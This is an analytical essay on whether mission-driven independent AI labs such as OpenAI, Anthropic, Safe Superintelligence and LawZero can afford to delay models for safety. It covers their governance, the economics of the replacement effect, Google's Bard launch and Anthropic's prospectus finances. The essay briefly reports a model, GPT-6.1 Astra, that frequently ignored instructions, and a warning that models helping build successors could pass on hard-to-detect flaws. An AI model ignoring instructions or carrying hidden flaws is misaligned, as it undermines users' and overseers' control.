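# Can mission-driven independent AI labs afford to put safety first?

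## What is the argument, and who makes it?

A frontier lab is a company or nonprofit that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some frontier labs belong to incumbents, large technology companies such as Alphabet and Meta that develop AI alongside older, highly profitable products like search and social media. Others are independent labs, which have no parent company and depend on their own revenue and outside capital. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes Claude. Safe Superintelligence is a younger independent lab.

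All three labs say they serve a public purpose, and each has at some point claimed that its structure lets it take more care over a dangerous technology than an ordinary company would. A lab that holds back a finished model for more testing loses sales in the meantime, and a rival may use the time to catch up or pull ahead. The claim is therefore partly about money, and someone who believes in a lab's mission can still doubt that the lab can afford to take that care.

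Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An independent lab has no older products to protect, so no existing business pushes it to release a model early.
2. Its governance (its legal form, and the rules on who picks its directors) permits it to choose caution over profit, or even requires it to.
3. Many of its staff joined because they care about safety, and they will insist on it.
4. It has, or can raise, enough money to bear the cost of caution.

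Therefore an independent lab can afford to put safety first, and can do so more easily than an incumbent.

The labs' founders made these four claims at different times and emphasized different ones. The claims are also somewhat in tension. An incumbent's existing business might push it to hurry, but could also pay for it to wait. A lab without such a business has to get the money from donors, investors or customers, who may object to a delay.

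Putting safety first can mean slowing down rather than stopping. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive Dario Amodei compared recent AI progress to a car that used to do 60 miles an hour and can now do 200. "Maybe let's only drive at 90 miles an hour," he said, in an interview quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). On this view, a lab has to be able to afford moving at less than half the speed it could, which is still 50% faster than before.

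### Some company law

Stockholders (or shareholders) own a corporation's shares and elect its directors. The directors form the board, which chooses the chief executive and oversees how she runs the company. Directors owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty, and stockholders can sue directors who breach it. In a 2023 account of its own governance, Anthropic pointed out that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors all belong to stockholders. It argued that these rights all push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests, whatever the law allows directors to do for the public.

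A nonprofit has no stockholders. It may earn money but may not pay its profits out to owners, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary stockholders, but its directors must by law balance the stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its founding certificate. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. How much profit directors may give up in balancing these interests is a separate legal question.

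### What the founders wrote and said

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the post, reasoned that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on doing good. They wanted a leading lab that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" by the time human-level AI came within reach. They also hoped the lab's goal and structure would matter most to "the best in the field", an early version of the claim about staff.

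OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion, and its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. But OpenAI later wrote that it would have to put billions of dollars into computing and staff, and to raise the money it created a for-profit company with a cap on what investors could earn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also gave a safety reason for the cap, explaining that with limited returns "we aren't incentivized to attempt to capture value without bound" and so to risk deploying something catastrophic.

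In 2018, between the launch and that explanation, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that made a much more specific promise. The promise concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

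This promise would be strange for an ordinary company, since it means helping a competitor win. It makes sense for a nonprofit, and OpenAI said in the same document that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach the goal. But OpenAI left the details to later "case-by-case agreements". It named nobody to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough or whether its odds of success were better than even, and it gave no outsider a right to invoke the clause. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which applies a legal term to a beneficiary that cannot vote out a director.

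The Charter also contains a tension. OpenAI held that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, and that it would need substantial resources. So it had to stay near the front of the race, pay what that cost, and remain ready to drop out. Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles* that the promise to drop out is missing from the principles OpenAI's chief executive published eight years later. Altman (2026) wrote more loosely in *Our principles* that he expects periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

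Anthropic's 2023 account emphasizes governance. The company argued that AI could do enormous harm to people who have no contract with it, and that ordinary corporate rules give those people no way to make it pay for that harm. It proposed combining public benefit corporation status with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually elect most of its board. For example, the trustees could ensure that executives had reason to examine new models for catastrophic risks, "rather than prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". But Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It said that public benefit and commercial success go together most of the time, because safety research requires frontier models and frontier models require money.

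After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever took nearly the opposite position on products when he and two co-founders launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing before that. Safe Superintelligence said its business model meant that safety, security and progress were "all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". This is the purest statement of the claim about older products, since it extends the claim to new ones. The founders still meant to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Hetzner (2024) pointed out at the time that they had not made clear how they would pay the bills and earn their investors a return.

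Amodei's version ties caution to commercial success. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its ability to foster a "race to the top" depended on its being a viable company, both technically and commercially. Amodei made the case again in a speech at the Nasdaq exchange on the day of Anthropic's stock market listing (covered by Bond in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*). He said that if Anthropic could make the right choices on safety "and still build an incredibly successful company", others in the industry would "be inspired to do the same", which he called a race to the top. This adds a step to the argument, because the benefit of one lab's caution now comes largely from other labs imitating it. It also makes the claim about money far more important, since a lab that went bankrupt out of caution would not inspire others to follow it.

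Amodei's position reverses that of OpenAI's 2015 launch post. The founders thought a lab could be careful because it did not need to earn anything, whereas Amodei thinks a lab should earn a great deal and that its earnings help make its care persuasive. He has also argued that safety helps produce those earnings. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, which are also the models the world needs to avoid disaster. If he is right, safety recovers a good part of its cost. That still leaves the hard case, in which a model works and customers want it now, but nobody has finished testing it.

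### Four meanings of "can afford"

People who argue about whether a lab can afford caution often mean different things by it. There are at least four questions:

- Is the lab legally permitted to accept the cost?
- Is it able to pay?
- Are the people in charge willing to?
- Can anyone hold them to it?

A lab may be legally allowed to delay a release and able to afford the delay, but still choose not to wait. Suppose a lab called Larch has finished a model, and its safety team asks for three more months of tests. Larch is a PBC with $6 billion in the bank. It spends $1.5 billion a month and takes in $1 billion, and it expects the new model to bring in another $0.3 billion a month. Waiting would cost it about $0.9 billion, because it would have $4.5 billion left after three months instead of $5.4 billion. Its lawyers advise that the board may accept such a loss for the sake of the public purpose.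 But a rival plans a launch for next month, and the chief executive wants to get there first. The directors agree with her, and nobody outside the boardroom has the power to stop them, so Larch releases the model.

If Larch instead had $1 billion in the bank and a board that badly wanted to wait, the money would run out after two months. The law would allow the directors to keep waiting, but they could not do so unless investors put in more money, and those investors might well require the release as a condition. If Larch had the original $6 billion and the board voted for the delay, Larch would wait and would deserve credit for it. But the decision would depend on these particular directors, and next year's board could choose differently.

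In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagined a very similar case, a dispute at Anthropic over whether to hold back an advanced model for "a couple of months" of extra tests. He worried that the founders and employees might join forces and neutralise the trustees, which bears on the last of the four questions. He also worried about willingness, since a costly safety decision would move the share price and give investors a reason to press the company. It is also unclear whether three months of testing would be an ordinary commercial decision, which Anthropic did not expect its trustees to touch, or the kind of situation it created them for.

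Anthropic itself separated two of the four meanings in 2023. It wrote that PBC status makes it "legally permissible" for directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public, which is why it wanted the Trust. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), judged Anthropic's legal form a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation or Google's old motto "Don't be evil", and said it might lead some investors to discount the stock. A lower share price makes new capital more expensive, so the legal form that allows a lab to be cautious could also leave it somewhat less able to pay for caution.

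Each statement by a lab tends to address only one of three questions: whether the lab is willing to put safety first, whether it has the money, and whether its directors are free to do so. At Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over the safety of new models, which concerns willingness. He added that the sale of shares had put the company in "a stronger financial position", which concerns money. The directors' freedom comes up in the prospectus, the disclosure document that a company files before it sells shares to the public. There Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times reported in *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. After reading the same prospectus, the blogger thezvi thought that the company was playing down its willingness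 to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow the pace of development on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The directors may rarely intend to sacrifice profit, even though the prospectus warns that they might.

### The two main objections

One objection is that a lab that depends on customers and investors will gradually compromise its mission to satisfy them, however sincere its founders were. Critics who make this objection can cite *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), which reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from the statement. The other objection is that the mission is marketing, because the lab advertises the danger of AI and then offers itself as the careful supplier. The Los Angeles Times found critics saying roughly this about Anthropic, whose prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, including catastrophe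 for humanity.

The same people often make both complaints, but the two call for different evidence. Critics who say a lab's commitment to safety has eroded accept that its founders once meant what they said, so they have to show that the lab's conduct changed as its need for money grew. Critics who call the commitment marketing don't accept that the founders were sincere. To answer them, a lab would have to point to sacrifices it has made that a company only pretending to be cautious would have avoided.

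## Does having no older products leave a lab freer to wait?

Supporters of independent labs infer that these labs have less reason to hurry because they have no search engine or social network to defend. Economists have studied a similar question since 1962, when Kenneth Arrow asked whether a monopolist or a newcomer gains more from an invention. He concluded that the newcomer does, which suggests that independent labs have more reason to hurry.

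### The replacement effect and its reversal

Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, treats a firm's incentive to innovate as what it would earn with the innovation minus what it would earn without it. Arrow saw that a firm with a profitable product has a lot of existing income to subtract. When it launches a substitute, many of the buyers would otherwise have bought the old product, so part of the new income only replaces the old. Economists call this the replacement effect. A newcomer has no old income to replace, so everything it earns is a gain.

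Arrow was writing about investment in cheaper production methods, but the reasoning also applies to launch dates, because a firm with little to gain from a launch loses little by delaying it. Older products can therefore make it easier to wait, at least for a firm that feels secure.

In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery showed that an incumbent's incentives change when its position isn't secure. If a rival is about to launch, the incumbent will lose some of its old income whatever it does, so it should compare the income from the new product with what it would have left after the rival arrived, which may be very little.

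Suppose an incumbent's old product earns $10 billion a year, and a new product would replace it and earn $12 billion. If a rival launches first, the incumbent earns $4 billion a year and the rival earns $6 billion.

| Who is deciding | Earns if it launches first | Earns if it does not | Gain from launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent with no rival in sight | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Incumbent with a rival about to launch | 12 | 4 | 8 |
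| Rival with no older product | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The incumbent gains a third of what a newcomer would when no rival is in sight, but more than the rival does when one is about to launch. It gains more in that case because it is trying to keep a monopoly that earns 12, while the newcomer can win at most a share of the 10 that two competing firms earn between them.

In practice the incumbent has to guess whether a rival is coming. If it puts the chance at one in three, it gains 4 on average by launching. If it puts the chance at two in three, it gains 6, the same as the newcomer. So a company whose products haven't changed can be more patient than the newcomer one year and more hurried the next, depending on how likely it thinks a rival is.

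Gilbert and Newbery had patents in mind, and a firm that gets a patent first can keep others out. An AI lab usually can't, since a rival can release its own chatbot a month later. Suppose the rival will launch anyway, so that moving first leaves the incumbent with 7 instead of 12, and its gain from moving first falls from 8 to 3. The threat still makes the incumbent hurry, since 3 is more than the 2 it would gain if it were secure, but much less than if moving first kept the rival out.

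*Product Innovation Incentives* points out that Arrow's result concerns a monopolist "unconcerned with preemption" who finds a better process. The paper shows that his ranking can reverse for new products, partly because a firm that sells both the old product and the new one can set their prices together. In one version of the model, the ranking reverses exactly when the new product is better than the old one. Uncertainty about who will finish first gives an incumbent less reason to hurry, because speeding up its research also brings forward the day its old income ends.

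The labs' argument holds only if older products give a company a reason to hurry. In these models, they do so mainly when a rival threatens them, and a secure incumbent may well be the most patient company in the market.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. By late 2022 it had let the public try LaMDA only in limited demonstrations. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google employees asked executives at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance.

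According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, chief executive Sundar Pichai and head of AI Jeff Dean said Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". The company was worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. In a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Gizmodo also contrasted Google with startups that had "little to lose".

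Independent labs say they can be careful because they have no older business, whereas Google's executives said having one was what made them careful. To add the executives' reason to the example, suppose the incumbent would lose 3, on average, from the damage a premature launch does to its reputation. If it is secure, it would gain 2 and lose 3 by launching now, so it waits. If a rival is about to launch, it would gain 8 and lose 3, so it releases the same model with the same known flaws. A startup that few people have heard of can ignore most of the loss of 3.

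Google behaved roughly as one would expect from these numbers. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that executives issued a "Code Red" in December to focus the company on AI, and that Google tightened its rules on publishing research. On 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. Google's own publicity showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. The executives had warned of very similar harm in December. Google still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March.

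Google had more to lose than a chatbot market. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* quotes Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak on the fear that language models would take market share and disrupt Google's position "as the entry point for people on the Internet". Google sells advertising from that position, so a successful rival could cost it money in a business separate from selling AI.

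It is hard to know how much of Google's earlier patience came from worry about wrong answers. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives the user less reason to click on an advertisement, so Google also had a commercial reason not to release LaMDA. This replacement effect and Google's stated concern for its reputation would each explain the delay. Both come from having older products, so either explanation counts against the labs' claim that having none leaves them freer to wait.

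Concern for reputation is also an imperfect substitute for concern about safety. A company protecting its reputation will hold back a model that would embarrass it, but may release one that is polite, accurate and very useful to someone planning a cyberattack. The independent labs could fairly say they worry about a different and larger kind of harm.

But OpenAI, an independent lab with very little older business to lose, ended Google's wait by releasing ChatGPT. This is only one case, and OpenAI may not have foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be. Still, the difference between the two kinds of company was sharpest in this case, and the company with older products waited.

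### What each kind of company has to protect

Besides having reputations to protect, incumbents can pay for a delay with profits from other products. Google kept earning advertising revenue from search while it held back LaMDA. An incumbent can also hedge by owning part of a rival. Alphabet, for example, is an investor in Safe Superintelligence. If the incumbent in the example owned a third of its rival, it would collect 2 of the rival's 6, and its gain from launching first would fall from 8 to 6.

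However, a company with many businesses has many that a rival's model can hurt. At Google, a rival's launch can create an emergency for search, for the advertising that search carries, or for the cloud business, whose customers may choose a provider partly for its models.

A new independent lab has no older products to protect, which is the best argument for the labs' claim that they can put safety first. ChatGPT put Google's main business in doubt, but a lab with no customers had no sales to lose. This advantage shrinks once the lab has customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. A lab that earns this much has an older product in its previous model, and each new model replaces some of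 the income from the last one.

Gulf News describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting a price war, which puts both in the position of the threatened incumbent. If either were secure, the replacement effect might now make it easier for that lab to wait. Both also depend mainly on one kind of product, so a lab whose models fell behind would have no advertising business like Google's to support it while it caught up.

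A product line does help in one way, because a lab can sell its other models while it holds one back. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model frequently ignored instructions, and launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. A lab with a single model and no other income would have found it much harder to scrap that model.

### Safe Superintelligence

A lab could avoid all this by selling nothing, as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised to do in 2024 under the slogan "scale in peace". The Chinese technology site 机器之心 notes in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that the company published no research over the next two years, and that its website had little more than a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

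Investors have funded SSI despite this silence. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that SSI had raised more than $3 billion by the summer of 2026 and that investors had valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia also invested in July 2026, but neither company disclosed the amount. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total at $7 billion. That total is only a rough guide, since the earlier $3 billion and Nvidia's $5 billion would add up to more.

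SSI wanted computing power as much as cash. It had been using Google's chips. Its deal with Nvidia gives it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new computing platform, which should increase its capacity to train models about tenfold. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed only after getting a rare look at SSI's secret research. Globes expects much of Nvidia's money to return to Nvidia through SSI's purchases of its chips.

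SSI has remained small, with a little over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Even so, it has lost one of its three founders, Daniel Gross, to Meta, according to Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*.

SSI has no customers to press it for a release, but it does have investors, and Globes reports that some of them are thought to be pushing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. One investor, Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, said on a podcast in early August 2026 that SSI planned to release its first model that month. No public release was reported in the weeks that followed, so either the plan slipped or Baker was wrong.

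The rumored model would keep learning after training by updating itself as it reads. Experts cited by Globes were unsure whether SSI had succeeded in making AI safer. If SSI releases a model before building a safe superintelligence, it will depart from its founding promise to sell nothing else first. That might still be a reasonable decision, but it would also suggest that investors can push a lab to release sooner without any pressure from customers, even when the lab told them at the start to expect a long wait.

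### LawZero

A nonprofit also has no investors who expect a return. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded LawZero in June 2025. It began with US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic. LawZero said it chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", as quoted in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

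LawZero wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions and has no goals of its own. Its first use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. In July 2026, LawZero announced a paper setting out a mathematical framework for the idea (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic feature published in November 2026.

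The money for this comes largely from governments. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, or US$216 million at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reported that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. LawZero will spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

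This is about seven times what the donors first gave, so an organization that wanted insulation from governments now relies on two of them. In the announcement by LawZero (2026), ministers from both countries praised the project for strengthening their technological sovereignty. A government that pays for national AI capacity will probably want results before an election, though these two may be willing to wait. LawZero has an independent board and still has private donors, including the Gates Foundation and Nvidia, to help it resist that pressure.

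### The price in scale

Both organizations are tiny beside the labs that sell products. OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was $12.3 billion, including stock-based pay. All the money SSI has raised would cover a little over half of that loss, and the Canadian and German money would cover about a day and a half of it. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because OpenAI also has to run its models for an enormous number of users. But neither SSI nor LawZero could pay for development on that scale, and neither has publicly shown a model that competes with the best.

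SSI is betting that it won't need to. Sutskever argues that progress now depends more on new ideas than on adding data and chips, and if he is right, 50 people with a good idea could matter a great deal. His deal with Nvidia shows he still wants a very large computer to try the idea on.

LawZero has less need to compete on capability, since a guardrail could be useful even if its makers never trained the most capable model. But the guardrail would have to work on systems such as Claude and Gemini, and it would protect people only where the companies that build or use those systems agreed to install it. LawZero can spend as long on its own product as its funders allow, but Anthropic and Google will still decide when to release their models.

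## What does a delay cost, and can an independent lab pay for it?

Anthropic competes at the scale that Safe Superintelligence and LawZero have avoided, and it had to publish its finances for its listing. Based on those figures, it could easily pay for a three-month delay, and it could probably survive a year without growth. A slowdown of several years would be much harder, because Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more money than it has.

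### Cash, profit and commitments

Cash is what a company can spend now. Operating profit is its revenue over a period minus the cost of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of its financing. Commitments are future payments it has already agreed to make. A company can have plenty of cash while making a loss, or make a profit and still be unable to meet its commitments.

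Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. Nearly all of this money came from investors. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion.

The listing, the largest on record, then nearly doubled the total. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) reports that Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the offering and that existing stockholders who sold shares received the rest. Anthropic raised about $26 billion more by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Adding both sums to September's balance gives about $249 billion, before subtracting the banks'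 fees and anything Anthropic has spent since.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It named $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts as a main cause of the loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Short-term contracts cost considerably more than long-term ones.

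Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion this way and the company's value triples, the promised shares are worth $3 billion. The company's accounts then show it owing $2 billion more and record a $2 billion loss, though no cash has left the company. Other stockholders do own a smaller part of the company once the notes become shares, but the charge doesn't reduce the money available to pay for a delay.

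The commitments are a much more serious constraint. Anthropic has agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months. The payments run until 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Anthropic's cash would cover about 28% of them, so it has to earn or raise the rest.

### A three-month delay

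Suppose Anthropic holds back a finished model for three months and loses a fifth of its third-quarter revenue, about $3.4 billion, as a result. If it saves nothing on costs, its operating loss for the quarter would grow from $0.6 billion to $4.0 billion.

That would be a bad quarter, but $3.4 billion is 1.4% of Anthropic's $249 billion in cash. The $3.4 billion equals about 18 days of the commitments due over the next year. At 4% interest, Anthropic's cash would earn about $2.5 billion in the same three months. Larch, the invented lab with $6 billion in cash, would have given up 15% of it for a delay of the same length.

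It is hard to say whether losing a fifth of revenue is the right assumption. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, so new releases matter. But the previous model still brings in revenue when its successor is late. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, even though thezvi thinks Anthropic went through a rough patch that quarter in the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. If he is right about the models, a fifth looks fairly pessimistic for one late release.

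The cost also depends on how long the effects last. If the lost customers never came back, Anthropic would lose $3.4 billion every quarter, or nearly $14 billion in a year. The delay might also set back all later growth by three months. If it did, and revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion a quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, Anthropic would earn about $22 billion less over the following year. Anthropic has enough cash to cover either loss.

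Customers can switch models quickly, at least on some platforms. At Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different AI models, open models (which anyone can download) handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August. But such easy switching also means that customers can come back when the delayed model is released.

Anthropic might also recover some of the lost revenue if it paused training and used some of the freed chips to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took less than a third of the company's spending on computing capacity in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic says it doesn't have enough capacity to meet demand. It would recover less if it only held back a finished model for testing, because its other research would still need the chips.

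### A year without growth

If a longer slowdown held Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter level for a year, revenue would total $68 billion. Operating costs in that quarter were about $17.5 billion, including about $10 billion for computing. If the non-computing costs stayed the same, they would come to $30 billion over the year. With the $69.8 billion of commitments falling due, the total would be about $100 billion, or $32 billion more than revenue.

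This may leave out a large bill. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once everything is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mint reports that either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the payments may not count among the fixed commitments. The table therefore shows the shortfall with and without these payments, in billions of dollars. Its first row uses Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion as of 31 October, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

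| Revenue over the year | Shortfall if the $69.8 billion covers all computing | Shortfall if SpaceXAI comes on top |
|---|---|---|
| 81 (October's rate holds) | 19 | 56 |
| 68 (third-quarter level holds) | 32 | 69 |
| 34 (third-quarter level halves) | 66 | 103 |

Even the worst of these would leave Anthropic with about $146 billion. The figures are rough and probably somewhat too pessimistic, because they count employees' stock-based pay as cash and assume Anthropic doesn't cut spending.

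Most of the shortfall comes from the rising computing bill. If computing stayed at its third-quarter cost, a year of flat revenue would produce an operating loss of only about $2.3 billion. The other $30 billion is for capacity that Anthropic ordered because it expected to grow.

The bill will probably keep rising after that year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If revenue were still flat, Anthropic would then be short by about $65 billion a year, and its remaining cash would last about three more years. Investors might refuse to provide more money long before the cash ran out, even though three years seems ample for testing a model, and Anthropic would have to get out of its contracts or start growing again.

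These deals would be difficult to get out of. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or would owe it regardless of use. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote. So using less computing to be cautious would save little money. Anthropic could cancel the SpaceXAI deal, but the notice period is as long as the delay in the first example.

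One financing deal also makes slow growth more expensive. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chipmaker Broadcom to cover lease payments. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would cost Anthropic nearly $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price.

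A delay's effect on the share price could be much larger than any of these costs. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to about 45% between the second and third quarters, and TechCentral.ie reports that expectations of its value fell from $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. Worries about cheaper rivals may explain part of that fall. Still, $500 billion is nearly 150 times the revenue lost in the three-month example. A lower valuation doesn't reduce Anthropic's cash, but it means the company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. At $83 a share, it has to sell 1.2 billion shares to raise $100 billion. If the price were a quarter lower, it would have to sell 1.6 billion.

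### OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI has less room to absorb a delay. It had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported. Quarterly figures are normally unaudited, even in a prospectus. OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts became public through a leak to the journalist Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion for that year, an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing to around $750 billion through 2030, according to Mint.

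Losing a fifth of a quarter's revenue would cost OpenAI about $1.3 billion and increase its quarterly loss by about 11%. That is small compared with its ordinary losses, which it already needs investors to cover. Nairametrics reported in early November that OpenAI had raised $11 billion, which is less than its operating loss for the second quarter alone, though part of that loss is stock-based pay and uses no cash. A lab that has to raise money this often gives investors many chances to ask why its next model is late.

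Alphabet, by contrast, reported an operating profit of about $112 billion for 2024, or an average of $28 billion a quarter. A loss of $3.4 billion would take about 12% of one quarter's profit, and Alphabet could pay it without drawing on savings or raising money. Anthropic now has enough cash to pay for the same delay, but it is harder to defend the claim that an independent lab can pay more easily than an incumbent.

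### What Anthropic tells investors about falling behind

The examples so far treat a delay as a loss of sales, but Anthropic also warns investors that it could lose its place among the leading labs. In a passage quoted by TechCentral.ie, it writes that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. The Indian Express article *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that, in its draft prospectus, Anthropic considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to remain competitive.

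Safety research also competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. In a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. Doubling that share would leave about 6% less for everything else. Anthropic could afford this, but chips are scarce, so it may not be able to buy replacement computing power quickly.

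The greatest pressure not to delay comes from using AI to build AI. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If each model speeds up work on the next, a lab that waits three months to use its newest model will start every later model three months late. As progress speeds up, its rivals will get further ahead in those three months. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to complete this process, known as recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

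Companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a listing is weak evidence that a risk is likely. A lab can also avoid much of the problem by letting its own researchers use a new model while it delays the release to customers, in which case it would lose some revenue but fall only slightly behind its competitors.

That works only if the model is safe enough to use inside the company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that a model helping to build its successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic also acknowledges that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. If Anthropic found such a flaw, it would have to stop its researchers from using the model too, and that kind of delay would set it back the most.

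## May directors of a public benefit corporation give up profit for safety?

Anthropic has enough money to hold back a model for three months, but its directors would be spending stockholders' money, and company law limits what they may spend it on. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors may give up profit for safety. Delaware law protects them well from stockholder lawsuits if they do, and about equally well if they choose profit instead. Directors of ordinary corporations also have more room for caution than many people suppose.

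### What an ordinary board may do

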